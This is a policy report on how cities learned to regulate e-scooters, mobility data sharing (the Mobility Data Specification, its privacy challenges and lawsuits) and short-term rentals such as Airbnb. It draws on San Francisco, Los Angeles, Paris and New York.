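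Uber began using private drivers in 2013, after regulators had let rivals that broke the rules continue operating. In 2018, by contrast, San Francisco refused scooter permits to Bird, Lime and Spin after they launched without authorisation. This should have discouraged other companies from doing the same, but the exclusion was short. Santa Monica gave Bird and Lime permits on the day San Francisco refused them. By October 2019 Lime and Spin had San Francisco permits too, and Bird had entered the market by buying Scoot. Skip, which had provided nine-tenths of the rides in the first months, lost its permit in that round. Other companies could reasonably have concluded that if they launched without permission they would lose about sixteen months of business in one city, and that following the rules did not guarantee they could keep operating.

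### The pilot and its revisions

San Francisco issued its first scooter permits as a pilot, with a fixed end and an evaluation planned before permanent rules. Halfway through, the SFMTA's *Powered Scooter Share Mid-Pilot Evaluation* (2019) concluded that the permits had greatly reduced complaints about parking and sidewalk riding. The city had received nearly 1,900 complaints in less than a month in spring 2018, when scooters operated without permits. From mid-October to the end of February it received 693, according to Axios' *S.F. scooter pilot has some encouraging results* (2019).

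Part of that drop reflects smaller fleets. Skip and Scoot together had about 600 scooters available on an average February morning, while Bird alone had put out more than 1,600 the previous spring. Complaints per ride are a fairer measure. The licensed companies drew just under three complaints per thousand rides, over nearly 250,000 rides. Bird gave more than 95,000 rides in its first 30 days, a figure quoted in *Exploring best practice for municipal e-scooter policy in the United States* (Riggs, Kawashima and Batstone, 2021). Even if LimeBike and Spin had each given as many, the spring rate would have been close to seven per thousand. So the improvement looks real, although some early complaints probably came from the shock of finding scooters everywhere.

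It is much less clear which rule produced it. The SFMTA credited the requirement to lock scooters to a rack or post. Brown, comparing several cities, found that few scooters blocked the sidewalk whether or not the city had such a rule, and that neither fleet size nor the number of companies predicted bad parking. Austin had the largest fleet of the five cities in one comparison and the second-lowest rate of bad parking, 0.6 percent. Across eight cities, 2.8 percent of scooters obstructed the way, while 23 percent of cars were badly parked in the commercial districts researchers observed. These findings weaken the case for fleet caps, which all 37 cities in Brown's survey had adopted. City staff defended limits more modestly, telling her that they can properly supervise two to four companies but not ten.

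The pilot did worse on equity. In a survey of riders, 82 percent were men and 68 percent had incomes above $100,000, though a Skip spokesperson questioned how representative the survey was. Few people had joined the discount plans for low-income riders.

The SFMTA then changed the rules several times. In July 2019 it made the programme permanent, and that October it issued four permits from a pool of eleven applicants, with stricter terms on safety, disabled access, labour and community engagement. In 2023, after a series of demonstrations, it required technology that detects sidewalk riding. It also began discounting fines for companies that moved badly parked scooters within an hour or two.

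That year the agency hired the consulting firm Fehr & Peers to review the programme. The firm's *Powered Scooter Evaluation Report* (2023) recommended keeping permits and attracting a third company. The firm also asked 582 riders how they would have travelled without a scooter. A third said they would have walked, about a quarter would have taken public transport, and about a quarter would have taken a ride-hail car. Only 6 percent would have driven alone. The climate benefit therefore depends mostly on replacing ride-hail trips.

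The consultants found that about two-thirds of the citations for sidewalk riding were on streets with no bicycle route of any kind, excluding the Embarcadero, a waterfront road with an unusual number of violations. Peskin told them that detection technology was his highest priority. Amanda Eaken, who chaired the SFMTA's board, thought safer bike lanes would do more, and the citations support her view. A city can't add bike lanes by writing permit conditions, and a department that has become good at writing them may be slow to notice when its own streets are the problem. This is close to the competency trap that Levitt and March described.

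### What other cities did

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's 2018 *Emerging Mobility Evaluation Report* assessed services from ride-hail to scooters against ten principles that the city had adopted in July 2017, on matters such as safety, congestion, labour and disabled access. It concluded that pilots had supplied the data and experience for permit systems, and that permits had brought bike share, scooters and small shared buses closer to the principles.

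The finding is plausible, but it is weak evidence about scooters, since no licensed scooter service had started when the report came out that July. Companies willing to join a pilot may also have been more cooperative from the start. The authority acknowledged that it did not have enough data from enough companies for a full evaluation, and that the city had no standard process for bringing new services into pilots.

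Pilots were common elsewhere. Riggs and colleagues found 183 US cities with some kind of scooter policy and classified 61 of them in detail. Of those 61, 33 (54 percent) had run a pilot. Fleet caps were also common, but equity rules varied widely. Brown's interviews suggest that officials usually began with their guidelines for bike-share stations and practices they had seen in other cities, then used the pilot to revise them. Los Angeles, for instance, already kept bike-share stations at least 15 feet from street corners and applied the same distance to scooters.

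*City-to-City and Temporal Assessment of Peer City Scooter Policy* (2020) followed ten mid-sized cities over roughly the first year and compared them on twelve kinds of rule. The cities agreed from the start on speed limits, safety, the removal of scooters and the bonds that companies had to post. Their rules on fleet expansion, equity and parking began far apart and became more similar. Learning within a wave should produce this pattern, but so would cities copying each other's rules, whether or not those rules worked. Fleet caps have spread with no sign that they improve parking, which is a reason to take copying seriously as an explanation.

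### Los Angeles and Paris

Los Angeles gave permits to many more companies than San Francisco did. *Governing Shared Mobility* (Castellanos Vanegas, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, traces the city's decisions through official documents and interviews with four of the people involved. In October 2017, a month after scooters appeared in neighbouring Santa Monica, a council member proposed a pilot for dockless vehicles. The city allowed scooters under temporary rules, then ran a one-year pilot from the spring of 2019. It approved eight of eleven applicants for a total of 37,000 vehicles, mostly scooters, though the companies never deployed many more than 17,000.

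The Los Angeles Department of Transportation (LADOT) assumed that companies cared most about fleet size, so it used the cap as a bargaining tool. A company could raise its limit from 3,000 vehicles to 10,500 by placing the extra ones in disadvantaged areas, where it also paid 70 percent less per vehicle. The official map of these areas included East Hollywood, and companies quickly found that they could put scooters just inside the boundary and serve tourists in Hollywood, two streets away. The San Fernando Valley and the districts just south of downtown got few scooters and few rides.

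San Francisco instead measured the same goal by the share of a neighbourhood within a quarter of a mile of a scooter. Fehr & Peers had heard of the boundary trick from one of the six cities they interviewed, and judged that this method prevented it.

Riders in Los Angeles took 9.8 million trips during the pilot. Nobody died, but 45 people suffered severe injuries, or 4.7 per million miles. The rate for motor vehicles, calculated from the county's figures, is about 0.04 per million miles. A car mile on a motorway is a poor comparison for a scooter mile downtown. Castellanos Vanegas would have preferred to compare scooters with bicycles but could find no mileage data for bicycles.

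Paris had less power. When private companies began leaving mopeds, bikes and then scooters in its streets, French law gave the city no clear way to license them or charge for the space, so city hall negotiated codes of good conduct that the companies signed voluntarily. A 2019 national law recognised that these fleets occupy public space, and in 2020 the city awarded contracts to three scooter companies by tender.

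Officials told Castellanos Vanegas that they could not really regulate the services at first and used the codes to learn about them. Deighton-Smith instead describes the delay in Paris as a deliberate choice to wait and see. Both accounts may be true, but governments that cannot act often present waiting as a choice.

In April 2023 Paris asked residents whether to keep rental scooters. Fewer than 8 percent of registered voters took part, and about 89 percent of them said no. The service ended that summer.

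| Test | San Francisco | Los Angeles | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Good: binding rules after 11 weeks | Mixed: temporary rules first, full pilot in 2019 | Poor: binding contracts about two years after launch |
| Data | Good on scooter locations, weaker on injuries | Good, through a live feed | Fair: companies agreed to share data under the codes |
| Enforcement | Good: seizure, fines and refusal of permits | Good on fleet numbers, weak on equity zones | Weak until 2020, strong afterwards |
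| Revision | Good to 2023, slower since | Pilot designed for learning | New methods as the law allowed, then a ban by vote |
| Results | Fewer complaints in the pilot, equity goals unmet | Control regained, equity goals unmet | Clearer sidewalks, fewer ways to travel |

The ban is hard to assess. Removing the scooters served two of the city's main goals, protecting pedestrians and making better use of public space, but set back another, giving Parisians more ways to travel. The contracts had run for less than three years, and a low-turnout vote does not show that the evidence had shifted against them. By this report's definition, the move from codes to contracts is better evidence of regulatory learning than the ban.

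### Ride-hail's lesson or the city's sidewalk

Officials in Los Angeles cited their experience with ride-hail. One LADOT official said that staff had "a front row seat to watching Uber and Lyft come in" and had been thinking about how to avoid a repeat. Another, speaking of Airbnb and Uber, said "those were really tough lessons the city had to learn from". People explaining decisions years later often make their reasons sound neater than they were, but there is also earlier evidence. In a 2019 podcast, LADOT's general manager complained that the city could not regulate ride-hail properly without detailed data. LADOT's scooter permit required such data for scooters, in a shared format called the Mobility Data Specification (MDS).

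The documents show that San Francisco reused a bicycle permit for scooters. SFMTA staff justified the scooter pilot by the city's "past experience regulating shared mobility systems", and gave car sharing, dockless bikes and electric mopeds as examples. They left out ride-hail, which makes sense because the agency had never been allowed to regulate it. SFBay's *Tide turning against wave of dockless electric scooters* reported that the scooter law resembled one on dockless bikes that Peskin had written the year before. The supervisors probably had Uber in mind as well, since Peskin's phrase "for the first time" suggests a contrast with earlier cases.

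The rival explanation is that scooters were easier to control because companies left them on city sidewalks, where the city could pick them up. California had not taken that power away, and AB 1112, a 2019 state bill that would have limited local scooter rules, failed. Paris shows how much legal power matters, because its sidewalks were just as cluttered but it could not require a permit until national law changed.

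But control of the sidewalk can't be the whole explanation. Wood and Hamidi (2019), in *Regulating the Ride*, found that many of the largest American cities had no ordinance on dockless bikes, although nearly all had the bikes on their streets. Riggs and colleagues likewise found that scooters caught many cities off guard in 2018, much as ride-hail had. Those cities generally managed their own sidewalks and had all watched Uber arrive, but they still didn't write rules in time. San Francisco also had a recent permit for a similar vehicle and a supervisor who was paying attention to Santa Monica.

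There is therefore good evidence that regulators applied what they learned from bikes to scooters, since the same agency could adapt a rule it already had. The evidence is weaker for ride-hail and scooters, where the lesson was mostly to act early and demand data, and regulators needed the legal power to do so.

### Did the rules drive companies away?

Critics said at the time that San Francisco was overreacting. *Beset By Homelessness, Rising Rents, Nightmarish Traffic, San Francisco Cracks Down*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, contrasted the city with Washington, D.C., which had been more welcoming. Washington later adopted much of San Francisco's approach, according to the National League of Cities. A stronger criticism is that fees, fines and caps made the business unprofitable. Twelve companies wanted to operate in San Francisco in 2018 and eleven in 2019, but only Lime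 and Spin applied in 2024. Some riders told the consulting firm Fehr & Peers that scooters cost too much, and the firm thought a third company might lower prices.

The fleet caps are unlikely to have held the scooter companies back, because the companies operated well below them. In April 2024 Lime and Spin could have deployed 5,500 scooters but averaged 3,120, and each scooter made about one trip a day, down from 2.3 just before the pandemic. Companies in Los Angeles also stayed far below their limit. A limit on the number of permits does keep companies out, however, as it did in 2018.

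Permit fees were also modest relative to revenue. At an early price of $1 plus 15 cents a minute, a 16-minute ride brings in $3.40, so a scooter that makes 1.7 trips a day, the San Francisco average in 2022, would bring in about $2,100 a year. Los Angeles charged a company with 3,000 vehicles roughly $137 per vehicle, or about 6 percent of that revenue.

Fines are a better candidate. SFMTA inspectors issued 10,856 citations in 2022, nearly four for every scooter on the street, so even at $50 each, the fines would have cost more per scooter than the Los Angeles fee. Fehr & Peers found that most of the other cities avoided fining companies, partly out of concern for the companies' finances. The SFMTA responded to this problem with discounts for quick removal.

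But companies were also leaving cities with lighter rules. The consultants described a difficult national market and expected few new entrants anywhere. Bird left San Francisco in February 2023 and filed for bankruptcy that December. Oakland also has just two companies for 2025–2026, Veo and Lime, according to the city's *E-Scooters*. San Francisco's fines may have helped push some companies out, but the wider decline would probably have left the city with only a few.

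Other critics think the city was too soft. On the local news site 48 Hills, *Supes learn of the serious problems with e-scooters* (2021) compared the SFMTA's record on scooters to the city's failure with Uber and complained that riders constantly ignored the rules. More recent figures give some support to both sides. Lime's ridership more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, reaching a record of over 260,000 trips in October 2025. KQED's *SF's E-Scooter Complaints Have More Than Doubled* (2026) reported that complaints about scooters rose from about 5,000 to more than 11,000 over the same period. An SFMTA official suggested that part of the rise was due to changes in the reporting system and confusion with other electric vehicles.

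In May 2026, the SFMTA's board voted to let Lime and Spin keep their permits until as late as June 2028 without reapplying. The board gave limited staff resources as one reason in *Resolution No. 260505-036* (2026), and staff wanted time for e-bikes and other new devices. The agency can still fine the companies and change where their scooters may park. But with only two companies left, it has much less bargaining power than in 2018, when it could choose among twelve applicants and make them compete on safety.

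## Getting operating data from companies

The main lesson city officials often draw from ride-hail is that they could not regulate companies without data on their operations. New York's experience supports this because the city could get the data. It licensed the bases that dispatched for-hire cars, and in January 2015 its taxi regulator, the TLC, suspended five of Uber's six bases for refusing to hand over trip records. Uber soon complied.

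Those first records gave the time and place of each pick-up and the licence numbers of the car and driver, so the city could count trips and map them. Without drop-offs, nobody could tell how long a driver had been working. In 2017 the TLC required drop-offs too, over Uber's objections, to enforce its limits on drivers' hours. A 2018 law then made companies with more than 10,000 trips a day report fares and drivers' pay. New York's pay floor depends on this kind of detail, because nobody could calculate the utilisation rate in its formula from pick-ups alone.

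California also collected trip data, but it let the companies file their reports confidentially, so San Francisco's planners had to scrape the apps instead. The state's utilities commission did not stop treating the reports as confidential by default until 2020, and the change applied only to reports for later years. Los Angeles's transportation department, LADOT, found that taxi ridership fell 51 percent between March 2013 and March 2017, after ride-hail arrived, but it had no records of the trips people were taking instead.

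### How the Los Angeles data standard works

Scooters were a service LADOT could license, and it required companies to share data as a condition of the permit. Until then, according to LADOT's *Year One Snapshot* (2020), every city asked for different data in a different form. Cities and companies had to negotiate each item, and companies built custom feeds or monthly reports that were expensive and of little use. LADOT wrote a common format, the Mobility Data Specification (MDS), and released the first part in June 2018.

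MDS is a set of application programming interfaces (APIs), which let computer programs exchange information. In the first version, the city's computer requested data and the company's computer returned records of past trips. In later releases, each request covered a single hour, and the company had to return every trip that ended in that hour. A second interface, released in April 2019 as the one-year scooter permits took effect, let companies send each event to the city as it happened. That October, LADOT added an interface for sending information from the city to companies.

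| Who sends it | What they send | When |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Registration of each vehicle | Before the vehicle goes on the street |
| Company | Each event, such as a drop-off by staff, the start or end of a ride, or a removal, with its time and place | As it happens |
| Company | The route of each ride | Within 24 hours |
| City | Rules in machine-readable form: caps, no-parking areas, speed limits, road closures | Whenever the rules change |

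Los Angeles set these timings for scooters, and the 24-hour limit on routes comes from Judge Hurwitz's later court opinion in *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022). Other cities can ask for less. In an earlier version of the standard, the Open Mobility Foundation's *Mobility Data Specification*, a trip record contains the number printed on the vehicle, a code for the trip, its duration in seconds and distance in metres, and every location reading along the route, but has no field for the rider's name.

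Checking a fleet cap is then mostly arithmetic. In its pilot year Los Angeles allowed each company 3,000 vehicles outside the areas the state classes as disadvantaged, plus 2,500 inside them and another 5,000 in the disadvantaged parts of the San Fernando Valley. Suppose a company has 2,900 scooters outside the disadvantaged areas at midnight. Its staff collect 500 of them overnight and put out 550 before breakfast. During the day riders bring in 190 from the disadvantaged areas and take 60 the other way. The events add up to

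2,900 − 500 + 550 + 190 − 60 = 3,080

The company is 80 over its cap, even if its whole fleet is far below the 10,500 total. But if the city counts only what staff put out and collected, the figure is 2,950 and the company is within the rules. The permit has to specify which count applies, because the data don't show which one is correct.

All of this assumes that companies report events accurately. LADOT's inspectors used an app that showed the reported position of every nearby vehicle, and in monthly audits they looked for scooters that were missing from their reported place or standing on the street unregistered. They found some scooters still on the street that companies had reported as removed. The department linked these cases to new scooter models, which suggests faulty software more than fraud, but either would make the count used to enforce a cap too low. If inspectors found 30 such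 scooters in the example above, the true count would be 3,110.

Parking is harder to check remotely. In May 2019, LADOT set up a special zone in Venice, the beach district with some of the most crowded sidewalks in the city. Companies could put scooters out there only between 5 and 10 in the morning, at 22 marked parking areas, with no more than five per company at each. A computer can check these rules from the drop-off events, but it can't tell whether a scooter is lying across a wheelchair ramp, because a location reading is accurate to about a metre at best. LADOT relied on its audits and residents' complaints to find such scooters, and companies had two hours to resolve a complaint.

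### From scooters to taxis and robotaxis

In November 2019 Los Angeles transferred its data standard, MDS, to the Open Mobility Foundation, a new non-profit that cities lead and companies can join. METRO Magazine listed Microsoft and the scooter companies Bird and Spin among the founders. Companies that operate in many cities have good reason to prefer a single data format.

Estimates of how far MDS has spread differ widely. The project's main page, the Open Mobility Foundation's *mobility-data-specification*, counts more than 200 cities and public agencies in 21 countries. The *Technical Tutorial* (2026) from POLIS, a network of European cities, puts the figure at over 1,200. The larger number may include every city where a company using the format operates, whether or not the city looks at the data.

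Taxis were the next industry to come under MDS in Los Angeles. Under rules from LADOT (2022), a taxi company has to report each event within five seconds and file the trip record within 30 seconds of the end of the ride. It must also record the car's position at least every five seconds, even when the taxi is waiting for a fare. Its computers have to check the city's list of digital rules between 1 and 3 a.m. every day. Uber and Lyft drivers do the same work on the same streets, but these rules don't apply to them because the state licenses them. Ride-hail inspired the requirement, but it ended up applying to taxi companies, which had already lost half their passengers to ride-hail.

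San Francisco also planned to bring its taxis onto MDS, and its timing was a small example of good evaluation practice. Danny Yeung, who managed taxi permits at the city's transport agency, wrote that the switch would wait until a trial of upfront fares had ended, so that the data would not change during the evaluation.

The standard expanded in 2023 to cover passenger cars of all kinds, including those without drivers. In April 2026, *OMF MDS 2.1 Release Candidate* (Schnuerle, 2026) announced version 2.1, which adds crash reports and enforcement records. Washington, D.C., pressed for the crash reports. The city requires notice within 12 hours of any robotaxi crash and within six hours of a delivery robot crash, and each company was choosing its own format for the reports, according to *Web conference notes, 2025.07.10 (MDS Working Group)* (Schnuerle, 2025). A common format would also help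 with assessing robotaxi safety claims, for which there is no common measure because reporting is inconsistent, according to *Future of Mobility* (Bomey, 2026). But a format gives a city no power to demand the data, and it can't stop a company from withholding the most important information, as Cruise did after a crash in 2023.

### The privacy objection

Civil liberties groups objected to MDS from early on, and their argument starts with how detailed the records are. A complaint by scooter riders in Los Angeles alleged that MDS located each scooter to within 1.11 centimetres, the precision of a coordinate written to seven decimal places. According to the standard, ordinary receivers are accurate to about five decimal places, or roughly a metre, which is still enough to pick out a house or a clinic.

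LADOT answered that the records carry no names. The riders replied that movements identify people, and cited research in which two random points of time and place were enough to single out half the people in a dataset. The figure matches a 2013 study by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues of fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people, in which four points singled out 95 percent. This evidence applies less well to MDS, because phone records link all of one person's points under a single code, whereas MDS links points to a scooter that different people ride. Identifying the rider on one trip therefore does not reveal that person's other trips.

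New York's taxi records are a closer comparison, and they support the riders' argument. In 2014 the city released records of some 173 million taxi trips, with no passenger details and with medallion numbers disguised. A software engineer recovered the numbers within hours. Anthony Tockar, a graduate student, used dated photographs of celebrities getting into cabs to find their trips and see where they went and what they paid. He also traced rides from a strip club to individual houses. A single outside fact, such as a photograph or a home address, would identify a scooter rider in the same way. Since 2016 the TLC has published pickup and drop-off locations only by zone, with about 260 zones across the city.

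The riders also worried about what a government might later do with the records. LADOT classed raw trip data as confidential, which exempts it from public records requests. Under the *LADOT Data Protection Principles*, contractors could use it only as the department directed, and LADOT promised a report on outsiders' requests for the data. These are sensible safeguards, but a later administration could loosen them. Even the Rockefeller Foundation, which helped found the Open Mobility Foundation, accepted that anonymised location data could be misused.

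A city could also do much of the work with less data. To check a cap on scooters, it needs the position of each parked vehicle but nothing about who rode it. To plan a bike lane, it needs only the total number of riders on each street, not their individual routes. The privacy objection is therefore persuasive for routes. It is harder to satisfy for the ends of trips, because the parking check uses the same location that can reveal a home address. MDS has since addressed some of the critics' concerns. It now lets a city list in advance which fields it needs, and it offers monthly summaries that hide any count below ten.

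### The lawsuits

Uber was the first company to fight the requirement. It owned JUMP, a scooter and bike company with a Los Angeles permit, and it warned of "an unprecedented level of surveillance", according to The Verge. Uber agreed to comply but then held back the real-time feed, and LADOT suspended JUMP's permit in late 2019. JUMP sued the city in March 2020. Two months later Lime took over JUMP's business, and the suit ended without a court ruling on its claims. Uber's warning is somewhat less credible because the company had spent years trying to keep trip records from regulators who had no interest in individual riders.

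Two riders with no such commercial interest, Justin Sanchez and Eric Alejo, sued in June 2020 with help from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. They argued that collecting the data was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution and broke a California law on electronic privacy. A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2021, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2022.

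The appeal depended on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to others. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court had refused to apply the doctrine to 127 days of a suspect's phone location records. Hurwitz, writing for the appeals court, distinguished scooters from phones, which report their location automatically and are almost indispensable to modern life. A rider chooses to rent a scooter, knows that the company tracks it, and leaves it on the street for the next customer. The court answered the concern that riders could be identified by quoting an earlier ruling that "an inference is not a search".

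The court ruled on the complaint alone, before any evidence, so it did not decide whether re-identification is easy. It held that the Fourth Amendment claim failed even if the allegation was true. It also did not decide whether the city had broken the California law, because that law lets the state's attorney general bring such a suit but not riders. ZwillGen's *Administrative Requirement for E-Scooter Location Records Not a Fourth Amendment Search* (2022) noted that police may still need a warrant to get one named customer's records. Cities may therefore collect the data under the US Constitution, but councils still have to decide how much they should collect.

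### Did the data change any rules?

Whether regulators learned varies by city. The case is strongest for New York, which could not have designed its pay floor as it did without the companies' records.

Los Angeles made some changes too. After the Venice zone began, complaints fell between June and September 2019 while ridership rose. LADOT had no comparison district, so part of the drop may reflect people getting used to scooters, but officials had checked compliance against events and inspections. The department also compared where people rode downtown with where crashes happened to decide how to spend about $2 million in permit fees, mainly on protected bike lanes. It found that its sticker-marked parking areas did not always match where scooter use was high, and planned to match them to the highest observed use. The feed also supplied the mileage used to calculate the pilot's injury rate.

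The city made its largest revision when it replaced the failed equity incentives, an example of learning within a wave. Drop-off records showed how little companies had done to serve disadvantaged areas, and LADOT's review concluded that the incentives had been insufficient. In July 2020 LADOT asked the council for new rules with a penalty schedule and a fee for each trip (LADOT, 2020), and the council approved revised rules in April 2021. The fee varied with the zone where a trip began or ended, so the city could not charge it without trip data.

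The volume of data was out of proportion to these uses. Porras (2021), then the department's chief sustainability officer, said the city's system received about four million requests a day. Most of the uses the Open Mobility Foundation lists for MDS concern enforcement, such as counting fleets and investigating complaints, or deciding where to put bike lanes. Few would help a city judge whether one of its rules was worth having. A city with a live feed could have tested a fleet cap, for example, by raising it in some districts and comparing complaints per ride with those in the others.

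Staffing is part of the explanation. *Measuring New Mobility*, a study of ten cases by the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, found that many public authorities lacked the technical skills or computer systems to process what companies sent them. It advised them to collect only what their legal duties require. It also found that very few had comprehensive reporting rules for ride-hail, the service that had led them to want the data. The Open Mobility Foundation's *Web conference notes, 2024.08.29 (MDS Working Group)* (2024) still described wider uses of Los Angeles's taxi feed as a potential benefit, two years after LADOT set its five-second rule.

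## Short-term rental rules and repeated revision

Scooter companies reported where their vehicles were because a city could take away their permits. For most of the 2010s American cities had no similar power over Airbnb, so their first rules for short-term rentals applied to the hosts. Officials could not enforce those rules without knowing which homes were being rented. An Airbnb listing showed the host's first name, some photographs and a rough location, and only guests who had booked got the address. An inspector had to identify the building in the photographs and then prove that someone had paid to stay there.

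Cities spent the next decade rewriting their short-term rental rules, and those revisions are the clearest case of regulators learning from experience with a single technology.

### Registration that hosts could ignore

San Francisco had long banned rentals of under 30 days in most apartment buildings, but many hosts had ignored the ban since Airbnb started there in 2008. In October 2014 the Board of Supervisors voted to legalise these rentals from February 2015 for residents who registered with the city. The main conditions still apply. According to San Francisco Planning's *FAQs on Short-Term Rentals*, hosts must live in the home, may rent it out for up to 90 nights a year while they are away, and must put their certificate number on every listing.

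Few hosts registered, according to a news report republished by Tenants Together, a tenants' group. Registering meant paying fees and accepting a limit on nights, while staying off the register carried almost no risk. Landlords who kept several flats for tourists could not have registered legally.

Airbnb's critics took Proposition F to the voters in November 2015. It would have cut the limit to 75 nights a year, whether or not the host was at home, and required quarterly reports from hosts and platforms. Airbnb spent more than $8 million on the campaign, and about 55 percent of voters rejected the measure, leaving the old limit in place. The following April, the city's budget analyst reported that hosts were still renting out 1,055 whole homes, 26 percent of those listed, for more than the legal 90 nights. Those homes averaged 200 nights a year, according to Fortune (2016). SocketSite (2017)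 reported that complaints about illegal rentals doubled in 2016 and again in the first quarter of 2017.

Chicago's experience helps to show what was missing, because the city passed a registration ordinance in June 2016 but only began receiving data directly from the platforms nine months later. *The Effects of Short-Term Rental Regulation* (Jin, Wagman and Zhong, 2024) compares the city's Airbnb listings with those in three other large cities. Over two years the number of active listings in Chicago fell 16.4 percent relative to the others, but the drop was statistically significant only after the data began to arrive. Hosts with one or two properties, who worried the city least, responded to the law at once. Hosts with three or more did not respond until the city had the data, and then many switched to stays of 31 days or longer, which the law did not cover.

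### Checking the booking instead of the listing

In June 2016 San Francisco's supervisors voted to penalise websites that listed unregistered homes. Airbnb sued within the month, and HomeAway, a rival platform, joined the case. They relied mainly on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. That August the supervisors rewrote the rule so that it no longer penalised listings and instead fined platforms up to $1,000 each time they took a fee for booking an unregistered home.

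In November a federal judge, James Donato, rejected the companies' three main arguments, and the two sides settled in May 2017. San Francisco City Attorney's *Deal protects homes, clears way for city enforcement* (2017) reports that the city had about 2,100 registered hosts at the time, while Airbnb alone had more than 8,000 listings. Under the terms it describes, hosts would have to enter a registration number, or show that they had applied for one, before they could post. They could apply through the platform. Each month the companies would send the city a list of their San Francisco listings, and when the city reported an invalid registration, they would cancel future stays and take the listing down. New hosts had 120 days to comply, and everyone else had 240.

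Airbnb's San Francisco listings fell from 8,740 in August 2017 to 4,191 the following January, according to the Marina Times. Bibler, Teltser and Tremblay (2024), in *How do Short-Term Rental Regulations Affect Market Outcomes?*, followed every listing in the metropolitan area that had ever taken a booking and compared San Francisco with nine nearby cities. Nights booked fell by less than listings did, 22 to 31 percent, so many of the deleted listings had probably been idle. The rule reached the hosts it was meant for, with bookings falling 40 percent among the quarter of listings whose hosts had the most properties and 28 percent among the rest. In the half of neighbourhoods with the fewest listings, they found no meaningful effect. They concluded that the registration rule would have done little or nothing without Airbnb's cooperation.

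San Francisco's settlement left other cities unsure whether they could impose such a rule on a company that refused to cooperate. Santa Monica's case settled the question for the western states. Its ordinance allowed residents with a city licence to host guests while at home, and banned other rentals of 30 days or less. According to Orrick's *9th Circuit rejects challenge to Santa Monica’s short-term rental law* (2019), platforms had to collect hotel tax, report listings and bookings regularly, book only homes on the city's registry, and charge no fee for "ancillary services", extras that could disguise an illegal booking. Airbnb and HomeAway argued that they could comply only by monitoring and deleting listings, and that Section 230 should protect them from having to do this because it is a publisher's work.

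The Ninth Circuit's *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica* rejected the platforms' argument that Section 230 barred the city's rule in March 2019. Section 230 protects a company when a law treats it as the publisher or speaker of someone else's content, but Santa Monica's rule regulated the company's own decision to accept or refuse payment for a booking. To comply, a platform had to check each booking request against the city's registry. The request results from a listing, but it is a separate message that the public never sees, and the listing could stay online even if it was unlawful. Companies might well find it easier to delete illegal listings, but the court held that this did not mean the rule required them to. It also rejected the free speech argument, holding that a booking is conduct and noting that hosts could still advertise on Craigslist (Justia, *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa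 Monica*, 2019).

Eric Goldman, a law professor who defends Section 230, accepted that the outcome was not new, since Donato had reached it in 2016, but he objected to the breadth of the court's language (Goldman 2019, *Ninth Circuit Chunks Another Section 230 Ruling*). The companies' complaint also has some merit. No site will go on displaying homes that nobody can book, so a booking rule has much the same effect as a listing rule. But a booking rule requires much less of a company, which has to look up a number on a list and never has to judge whether a host's description is truthful or legal.

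### New York's Local Law 18

New York had banned most short stays for decades before it had any practical way to enforce the ban. Since the late 1960s, city law has allowed home rentals of under 30 days only for up to two guests staying with the permanent occupant. The state added its own ban in 2010, which hosts widely defied, as the UCLA Anderson Review noted. The Mayor's Office of Special Enforcement (OSE) pursued hosts individually. The city issued over 15,000 violations between 2017 and 2021, but it counted 43,000 illegal listings in 2018 alone, according to Landlord v. Tenant's *Court Upholds NYC Rules for Registration of Short-Term Apartment Rentals*.

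Next, in 2018, the council required platforms to hand over details of their hosts every month. A federal judge blocked the law in January 2019, ruling that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment. In 2020 the council narrowed it to periodic reports on certain kinds of listing. Officials then had more information about rentals, but they could still act only after the rentals had taken place.

The council passed Local Law 18 in 2021, and it became law in January 2022. It finally required a check before each booking. Hosts must register each home with OSE, which must refuse to register rent-regulated apartments and homes in any building whose owner has asked to be on a prohibited list. Chicago's 2016 ordinance had a list with the same name. Under the New York City Administrative Code, a booking service may not take a fee until it has used the city's electronic verification system. The penalty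 for each unverified booking is $1,500 or three times the revenue, whichever is lower.

OSE's director, Christian Klossner, estimated in a court filing that about 55 percent of Airbnb's revenue in the city came from illegal listings, according to Skift's *New York City Has Approved Only 257 Short-Term Rental Registrations* (2023). Airbnb sued over the rules, and Judge Arlene Bluth dismissed the case in August 2023. She wrote that they would "likely not be perfect" but dealt with the main obstacle to enforcing the ban, Insurance Journal (2023) reported.

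The city was not ready when enforcement began on September 5, 2023. A week earlier, it had approved only 257 hosts. Skift's *NYC Enforcement Boss on Short-Term Rental Law* (2025) reports that OSE added ten staff and borrowed ten police cadets for two months to clear the backlog. The average processing time then fell from 88 days to seven. Law-abiding hosts who lost the autumn season while waiting for approval had a fair grievance, even if many applicants could never have qualified.

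Listings fell sharply on any measure, though the measures differ. The NYC Office of Special Enforcement (OSE) counts more than 38,000 active listings on a single site at the start of 2023. *What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish?* (2026), from the data newsletter datastream, starts from almost 13,000, apparently counting only whole homes offered for under 30 nights, and finds about 1,600 left. The number of legal hosts passed 3,500 in the year to June 2026, according to OSE's *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host* (2026). That year the office revoked registrations for the first time, all 17 of them because hosts had made false statements. The city still needs investigators because looking up a registration doesn't reveal false statements on the original application.

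### What happened to rents and hotel prices

Supporters of the law had promised quieter buildings and more homes for New Yorkers. They largely delivered the quieter buildings. Council member Gale Brewer, whose office used to get regular calls about drunken guests, told reporters that the calls had stopped (To Vima, 2025).

Research from elsewhere had given supporters good reason to hope that the rules would make housing more affordable. Koster, van Ommeren and Volkhausen (2021) studied Los Angeles County, where 18 of 88 cities had severely restricted short-term rentals. Comparing places on either side of city borders, they found that the rules halved listings and lowered house prices by 2 percent. Rents also fell by 2 percent in a separate comparison. Wachsmuth and St-Hilaire (2024), in *Supply, demand, or stickiness?*, studied Canadian towns that limited short-term rentals to the host's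 main home at different dates, and found that rents fell in the years after a town did so. In New York, Calder-Wang (2021), in *The Distributional Impact of the Sharing Economy*, had estimated that Airbnb cost the city's renters $2.4 billion, as higher rents outweighed what some of them earned from hosting.

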